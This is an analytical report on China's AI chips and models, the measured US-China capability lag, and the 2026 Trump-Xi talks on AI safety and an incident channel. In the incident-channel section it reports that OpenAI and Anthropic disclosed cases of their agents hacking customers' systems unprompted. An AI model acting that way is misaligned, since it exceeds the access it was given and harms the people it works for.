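DeepSeek kept preparing its models for Chinese hardware. In August 2025 it said V3.1 used a format optimised for "soon-to-be-released next-generation domestic chips", according to Fortune (2025). *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* reported that the company let Chinese chipmakers, but not Nvidia or AMD, test V4 before its release. Chip companies usually get early access so that they can tune their software.

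DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them for each token. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a kernel design that lets a chip calculate for one group of experts while it exchanges data for the next. DeepSeek tested the design on Nvidia and Ascend chips and found that ordinary inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as it did with the steps run separately. The company published the Nvidia version of the code and did not compare the two chips' speeds.

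The report also gives a rule for how fast the links must be. V4-Pro's experts need 6,144 operations for every byte they exchange, so each gigabyte per second of bandwidth supports about 6.1 trillion operations per second. Huawei advertises 1,000 GB/s in each direction for the Ascend 950, which would support six times the chip's peak 8-bit rate. Real bandwidth will be lower when distant chips share links, but the size of this margin suggests that reliability and software are bigger obstacles than link speed for such a model.

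It isn't clear how much of V4's training DeepSeek did on Ascends. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used the chips for some of the training, but according to Tech Buzz China, Huawei did not specify the stage in its statement. Much of the work after the main training consists of generating and scoring answers, which is similar to inference. DeepSeek could have used Ascends for that part even if it used Nvidia's chips for the rest.

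In December DeepSeek gave much better evidence about inference. It published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash, a smaller model, and said the Ascend 950 was already handling substantial live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, the median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received about 138 tokens a second.

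Those speeds depended heavily on caching, the reuse of stored results from text the system has already processed. 凤凰网 reported that the average request contained 98,440 tokens and that 97.2% of input tokens came from the cache. That left about 2,760 new tokens per request. Each chip handled 929,600 input tokens a second including cached tokens, or 26,030 excluding them.

DeepSeek also calculated that each chip earned about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. *国模国芯加速协同 昇腾950DT承接DeepSeek大模型推理* (2026), from the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, compared this with 318 yuan on an unnamed platform and called the lower figure a cost advantage. But both figures measure revenue, and at the same prices a chip that earns less is producing less.

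All these figures are DeepSeek's own. Anyone with the right chips can now test the code, but outsiders can't check how much of DeepSeek's traffic runs on Ascends.

In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) call Huawei's software "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. They ran their own tests on a 950PR, so their view doesn't depend only on the companies' claims. But much of the progress comes from DeepSeek, which in September released Ascend versions of six of its software tools. A company without engineers like DeepSeek's may still find CANN difficult to use, especially for a model that DeepSeek and Huawei haven't tuned.

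### Meituan's 50,000 chips

The strongest claim about training comes from Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company. In June 2026 it said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, on more than 50,000 domestic chips, and that no training failure had forced it to go back to an earlier copy of the model.

Tech Buzz China checked whether this was plausible. LongCat uses about 48 billion weights per token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens, which takes about 10²⁵ operations. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950 but fits the 64-gigabyte 910B. At 30% utilisation, and allowing for interruptions, the run would have needed about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. H800s running at the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3 would have needed about 340,000 chip-days, a fifth as many.

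The claim is therefore believable, but nobody outside Meituan has verified it. The company didn't disclose how long training took, how often chips failed or what utilisation it achieved. If the chips were 910Bs, TSMC may have made many of their dies. Outside tests confirm that LongCat is a competent model, at about the level of Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Huawei's chips could probably complete a very large training run by 2026, but no one has shown that such a run produced a frontier model.

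### The leaked four-to-one ratio

The leaked and still unconfirmed transcript of Liang's investor meeting also contains a comparison with Nvidia. Liang purportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to some 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Tech Buzz China estimated how many Ascend 950DTs would match one Blackwell GB300 on different measures:

| Measure | Ascends per GB300 |
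|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Inference | 2.9 to 3.3 |
| Peak arithmetic in the same format | about 5 |
| Large-scale training | 8 to 10 |

Four to one is thus a reasonable rule for inference but overstates Huawei's performance in training. The estimates come from a model of the hardware rather than a side-by-side test. They also don't show that the transcript is authentic, because anyone who knew the published specifications could have arrived at a similar ratio.

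Tech Buzz China calculated that 16,000 Ascend chips could plausibly serve DeepSeek's paying customers and do much of its post-training. It thought DeepSeek and Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, still reserved Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. The quality of Chinese models is therefore weak evidence of how good Huawei's chips are.

### How many months behind

Analysts usually measure the lag by how long ago an American model was as good as today's best Chinese one. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that V4-Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

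CAISI's method treats models like students taking exams of varying difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimated model abilities and task difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. V4-Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the best model tested, scored 1,260. On a task that V4-Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

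On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4-Pro looked only about two months behind the US frontier, although DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months in its report. The table shows CAISI's results, in per cent, to illustrate why the choice of benchmarks matters.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SMT 2025, mathematics | 99 | 94 | 96 |
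| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles (non-public) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench, rewriting software (non-public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |

The best models score close to the maximum on the first two tests, so large differences in ability barely show. Developers can also prepare their models for public tests. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the result, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the scores and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own results.

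The gap looked smaller in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

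In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compared K3 with the US frontier on two indexes. K3 was about 1.5 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives heavy weight to coding and office-like tasks. It was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind in preliminary results on Epoch AI's index, which uses a method similar to CAISI's. The scores give a similar estimate, since K3 had about 155.5 points and Fable 5 had 160. Epoch AI finds that the frontier gains 14 points a year, so the 4.5-point gap represents about four months of progress.

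The lag was larger in some fields. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test of attacks on 41 software flaws. The best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

By December, American companies had pulled ahead again. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that no Chinese model remained in the top ten on Artificial Analysis's index. The best, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The gap had been 4 points in January. Part of the increase came from a new version of the index, which gives 60% of the weight to non-public questions. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in just over a month, as the top American score rose by 7 and the top Chinese score by 1.

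At that month's pace, 18 points would be about three months of American progress. The true lag is probably longer, because that month had an unusual burst of releases. On Epoch AI's index, K3 was slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which was ten months old by early December, so the lag was at most roughly ten months, even if no Chinese lab had improved on K3. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the lag at up to nine months in late November. Five to nine months is a reasonable estimate for December, close to the average of seven months that Epoch AI has found since 2023.

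### What the estimates leave out

Gaps measured in percentages are even less reliable than gaps measured in months. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% gap from Stanford University's AI Index, and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3%. In December, MiniMax-M4 scored 28% below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. Each percentage depends on the test's scale, and a small difference near the top of an easy test can represent a lot of progress.

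Lags measured in months can also mislead, because they can shrink when the leader speeds up. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were four months behind closed ones but 8 points behind on its index, a gain that normally takes the frontier almost seven months. The American frontier had moved unusually fast, so a large gap in ability amounted to only four months.

Unreleased models may make the American lead longer than it appears from public releases. Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and gave selected organisations access. Chinese labs presumably have unreleased models too, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend about a month longer on safety testing. scaling01 expected Chinese labs to match Mythos 8.6 to 11 months after its announcement.

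For everyday users, price and speed can matter more than the last few months of progress. AI researchers were still using Zhipu's GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026). In CAISI's tests, V4-Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. But Chinese models have lost much of this price advantage. Huxiu reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.4 costs $5.08 per task and scores 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs $1.01 and scores 57.

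### Months apart in models, years apart in chips

A lab can make up for weaker chips by using more of them or training for longer. Tech Buzz China estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a training run the size of K3's in about 49 days, while the same number of GB300s would take five days. The Huawei run would cost far more in chips and electricity, but the model would be ready only about six weeks later.

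Total computing power matters more than the quality of one chip, and even a large shortage of it translates into a fairly short delay. Epoch AI's estimates of the yearly gains from better methods (threefold) and from larger training runs outside China (4.8-fold) imply that the frontier's effective computing grows about 14-fold a year. If a Chinese lab uses the same methods but has k times less computing for each run, then:

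lag in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(14.4)

A fourfold shortage gives a lag of about six months, a tenfold shortage about ten months, and a hundredfold shortage about 21 months. The formula is rough because the growth figures are uncertain and benchmark scores don't depend on computing power alone. But it shows how Chinese models can be only months behind despite a very large disadvantage in chips.

Lin Junyang's estimate of a ten- to hundredfold American advantage in computing power would imply a lag of 10 to 21 months if it applied to each training run. The measured lag is shorter, possibly because Chinese labs concentrate their chips on fewer runs or use better methods than the formula assumes.

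Those methods draw partly on published research. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, an optimiser that outside researchers had described, and built on other groups' techniques for overlapping calculation with communication. Chinese labs also publish many of their own designs, so each can learn from experiments that others have paid for.

A computing shortage may hurt experiments more than the final training run. Tech Buzz China thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of a project's computing, and the rest goes to testing designs and data, smaller models and post-training. A lab short of chips has to test fewer ideas and can lose time before the final run begins.

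The shortage is also easier to see in serving users than in benchmark scores. An evaluator needs only enough chips to run one copy of a model, while a company with millions of users needs thousands. Two countries can have models of similar quality but very different capacity to run them. This capacity also increasingly affects research, because developers use AI agents to write code and run experiments. CFR suggests that the American lead may be widening for this reason.

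### Learning from American models

Chinese labs may also save computing power through distillation, either by training their models on the answers of stronger American models or by using those models as graders. Distillation is a standard technique, and DeepSeek used it to combine several of its own specialist models into V4. The dispute is about distilling models from competitors who forbid it.

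Anthropic has repeatedly said that it traced such copying to Chinese labs, according to scaling01. The Decoder reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's technology. The Decoder argues that K3's weakness in cyberattacks supports the accusation. That would make sense if American models refused to answer the cyberattack questions that a copier most needed, but Moonshot may instead have put less work into that field. Chinese models have also improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about autumn 2025. Distillation could explain this too, although catching up is generally easier than leading.

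These accusations come from a competitor and a rival government, and none of this evidence shows how much distillation helped. A lab that depends on distillation should struggle most with abilities that American companies have not released or have blocked, and should fall behind when those companies detect and stop the copying. Huxiu and Ahmed both list American efforts to stop distillation among the reasons for China's difficulties in late 2026.

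### What the lag reveals about the controls

For most of this period, Chinese labs did not fall further behind the US frontier. The lag Epoch AI measured peaked at 14 months and later fell to as little as four. Former officials' defence of the chip rules implied that the gap would grow as training outgrew the labs' old Nvidia chips. The measurements count against the idea that the controls would soon widen the gap steadily, but they don't show that the controls had no effect, because Chinese labs might have drawn level without them.

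The widening of the gap in late 2026 fits the prediction better, but it coincided with several American releases, a new version of the main index and the crackdown on distillation. If limited computing power is the main cause, the gap should persist after the next round of Chinese models and be widest in work that needs many experiments or long runs by agents. If distillation is the main cause, Chinese labs with similar computing power should trail by different amounts, depending on how much access they had to American models.

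## May to November 2026: the Trump–Xi talks on AI safety

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and discussed AI each time. Their governments had held no official AI talks since those in Geneva in May 2024. They agreed to start a dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but published very little about how either would work. The table gives the main results as officials on each side described them.

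| Meeting | American officials | Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 13–15 May | possible cooperation on "guardrails" | a new dialogue on AI, with no date |
| Washington, from 24 September | a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November; a channel for incidents | a channel for AI incidents; a dialogue in November |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | "minimum guardrails"; humans involved in military decisions | a call by Xi for coordination on safety risks and for human control of AI |

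### Beijing in May

On the flight out of Beijing, Trump told reporters that the two leaders had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Asked what kind, he said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi*. China's government announced an AI dialogue, but Washington had issued no similar statement by the following week, when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*.

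Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the two sides had not discussed chip export controls, but Trump said Nvidia's H200 had come up. The US had already approved H200 sales and China was holding them up, so the leaders could have discussed the chip without discussing US export controls. China agreed to AI talks without any announced concession on chips.

### Washington in September

The first session took place four days before Xi's visit to the White House. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had described the planned talks as the first of Trump's second term to deal only with AI, but officials combined them with trade talks. China's commerce ministry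 called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

On the morning of the summit, Trump said that AI would be a big topic, but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But in his opening remarks, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

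The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. It also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Researchers normally use that term for AI far more capable than any human, but Trump uses it for AI in general. China's government also announced the incident channel (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

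Three days later Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because that would make it harder for American companies to stay ahead. "We're leading now," he said (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). This doesn't strictly contradict the September agreement, because a government can warn another about an accident without limiting what its own companies may build.

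### Shenzhen in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two governments to use the dialogue to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Washington had few binding rules of its own to offer as an example. Under an executive order from June, American developers can choose whether to submit their most advanced models for government review.

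After the meeting on 19 November, Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He said they "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could stifle AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported.

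China's account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention guardrails, the dialogue or the incident channel. According to EconoTimes, the foreign ministry's account doesn't describe an agreed safety mechanism either.

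The next day, Bessent made the most specific claim about Shenzhen when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Later in the interview he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation". That could be a much weaker promise, because it might require only that a person approve the start of a campaign, whereas the first version would apply even to an air-defence system that has seconds to choose a target.

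Xinhua's article doesn't mention a military agreement. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was much firmer, because both governments published the same key phrase after more than a year of negotiation. Bessent may have been describing Xi's general remark about human control, which is similar to what Beijing has said since 2023. Until China confirms a military commitment, his account shows only how one American participant understood the conversation.

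### What is still undefined

The dialogue met in September, but it isn't clear whether it met again in November as planned. American officials described the November session as a follow-up. Bessent said only that Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue.

Berkowitz notes that the governments have also not said which incidents are serious enough to report through the incident channel or what they would tell each other. The channel could be useful if an AI agent broke into another country's computers without instructions, because the victim might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. KSL reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed cases in which their agents hacked customers' systems unprompted. But it's unclear whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about such a case if it affected only American companies. Each government would also have to decide how much to reveal about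 what its models can do.

*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, written by Godek and Elmgren before the September talks, proposes a permanent arrangement based partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such dialogues last when they meet regularly, cover a narrow subject and give both sides something useful. By that standard, the new dialogue has started weakly, because it covers all the risks and benefits of AI and the governments have announced a date for only one follow-up meeting. The leaders have another chance to settle the details in mid-December, when Bessent expects them to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

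### Who needed the talks?

Bessent said in May that the two countries could hold these talks because the United States was "in the lead". Some Chinese commentators said instead that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing that lead. Both accounts suit the people giving them, since Bessent's credits American strength for the progress and the Chinese one treats China as an equal that Washington can't ignore.

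Neither explanation fits the timing especially well. If a large American lead brought China to the table, the Geneva talks should have gone better than those of 2026, because the best Chinese models were about 14 months behind at the time of Geneva. If fear of losing the lead drove Washington, it should have wanted guardrails most in September, two months after Kimi K3 came within a few months of the US frontier. Instead, Trump rejected guardrails that month and accepted "minimum" ones in November, when the American lead had grown again. But Trump's position shifted so often that it is a poor measure of what his government wanted.

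The two accounts are also compatible because "the lead" can refer to chips or to models. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips. Chinese models were only months behind. An American official could therefore be confident about the lead in chips and still worry about the lead in models.

### What the talks suggest about China's motives

Earlier events offered little support for the idea that Beijing wanted safety rules in order to slow the United States, but the 2026 meetings fit it slightly better. Xi asked for common rules when China was behind in AI, and Trump refused them because the United States was ahead. In July Xi had also called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes.

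Xi did not publicly propose a limit that would fall mainly on American developers, such as a cap on the size of training runs, which suggests that slowing the United States was not Beijing's main aim. If it had been, Beijing's interest in AI safety should have faded as Chinese models improved. But its language about human control barely changed between 2023 and 2026, while the lag behind American models shrank from over a year to a few months and then partly widened again.

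The events fit better with the idea that a country far behind distrusts agreements and becomes more open to them as it catches up. In Geneva, the Chinese delegation reportedly dismissed American worries about runaway AI. Two years later, when China was much less far behind, Beijing was the first to announce a dialogue. However, several other things had also changed by then, and two rounds of talks are too few to separate their effects.

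The bargaining explanation holds only in a loose sense. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), Beijing wanted to extend the trade truce and prevent new tariffs and export controls. Safety talks may have helped by keeping relations calm, even if China did not ask for chips in return.

Washington announced the rule on rented computing power three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xi still called for more coordination, which is evidence that cooperation on safety did not strictly depend on chips. If it had, he might have dropped the subject, as China did with climate talks in 2022. The evidence is weaker if China cancelled or delayed the November session because of the rule.

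### Fear of American hacking tools

The unusual hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, gave Beijing a newer reason to talk. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says this was partly responsible for the momentum before the May summit. Chinese officials first suspected American hype, or an excuse to deny China access. Later they worried that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools and keep them from China, leaving its telephone networks, infrastructure and logistics exposed.

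This explanation also depends on China lagging, but in exploiting software flaws rather than in AI generally. A government that fears an attack wants warnings, ways to stop an incident from escalating, and rules against misuse, but it doesn't need to slow the training of new models. The incident channel fits those wishes closely. The fear also had some basis, since the British and American test later found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models at exploiting software flaws.

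Americans had similar worries about China. In November, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. By September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had announced that their companies were slowing development as a precaution. These announcements came too late to explain the May agreement, but they may have made it easier to agree on the incident channel. Sarah Kreps, a technology-policy researcher at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because they value AI for competition.

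If the hacking explanation is right, China will probably press for details about the channel and for access to defensive tools, and lose some interest once its own models can find the same flaws.

Lee also points out that Beijing regards AI agents as a chance to leap ahead. She expects it to introduce more rules while speeding up development, so Chinese support for a safety agreement would not mean China planned to slow down.

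### The trade truce

Better relations between the two governments may be enough to explain the talks, regardless of who was ahead in AI. In October 2025 in Busan, South Korea, Trump and Xi agreed to avoid major escalations, especially in American chip controls and Chinese controls on rare earths and other important minerals. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, writes in DigiChina that the main purpose of the Beijing summit was to reaffirm this pledge. Fudan University (2026) likewise credits the summit's language about "strategic stability" with helping to make the discussion of AI more practical.

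The choice of negotiators supports this explanation. Diplomats and security officials had handled the Geneva talks, but in 2026 the Treasury secretary and a vice premier discussed AI during trade negotiations. They already met regularly and had other business that neither wanted to disrupt, which may have made it easier to add AI to the agenda. But because the AI talks are tied to the trade negotiations, a trade dispute could end them.

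The truce lasts until January 2027. If the governments let it lapse but keep discussing AI incidents, shared fear of the technology would look like the stronger motive for the talks. If they abandon both, the talks probably depended on the truce. The trade explanation still doesn't explain why the September agreement was about AI incidents, since two governments that only wanted to look friendly could have chosen an easier subject.

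### Should Washington trade chips for safety?

American officials want information about China's most advanced AI models and a way to check Beijing's safety promises, and Beijing is unlikely to give either freely. Washington controls chips that Chinese AI companies want. The case for a trade is that distrust alone gives Beijing a strong reason to refuse inspections, so it needs something valuable in return. Washington could also approve chip exports in small batches and stop if China broke the agreement.

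Such a deal is hard to balance because the United States could not take back chips it had delivered if China withdrew its promise, which it could do at any time. A company with 100,000 H200s running at 35% of their peak 16-bit rate could still repeat a training run the size of GPT-4's about once a week. The two governments also have no agreed test for a "safe" model and no inspectors, so Washington might not know that China had broken the agreement until long after the chips arrived.

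A trade could also give Beijing a reason to withhold precautions that would protect China anyway until it gets chips in return. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* therefore argues for regular meetings where technical experts share research and plans for assessing risk, rather than a negotiation in which each side gives something up. Once the experts had built some trust, they might discuss red lines and limits on releasing models. The governments would handle export controls separately.

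That approach avoids turning safety into a concession, but it may not achieve much. Experts can agree on how to test a model without their governments agreeing to act on the results. It is also difficult to keep chips out of the talks when Beijing sees the export controls as proof of American hostility. The Geneva talks reportedly turned to chips almost at once.

Washington may not have the right chips to offer. Beijing has held back purchases of the H200, and Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China. Lee describes a dispute in Beijing between security officials, who will accept American chips only as a temporary measure, and those who want faster development. An offer of H200s might please Chinese AI companies without persuading the officials who would have to approve a safety agreement. A more tempting offer, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips or the machines that SMIC can't buy,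 would require Washington to give up much more of its advantage.

China would also have to believe that the offer would last. A Chinese negotiator who remembered Washington's reversals on the H20 could reasonably expect a future administration to cancel any relief. New controls have so far been no more effective as pressure, since China announced no concession on AI after the rule of 16 November.

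The United States may in any case trade any concession on chips for rare earths rather than for safety commitments. China can use its controls on rare earths to demand chips without offering anything on safety, and the Busan pledge already linked rare earths and chips. Triolo suggests that Washington instead consider letting China use models like Mythos to help protect important infrastructure. That would directly address Beijing's fear of attack without sending it any chips. But a model that finds flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker, so the United States would have to control what Chinese users did with it.
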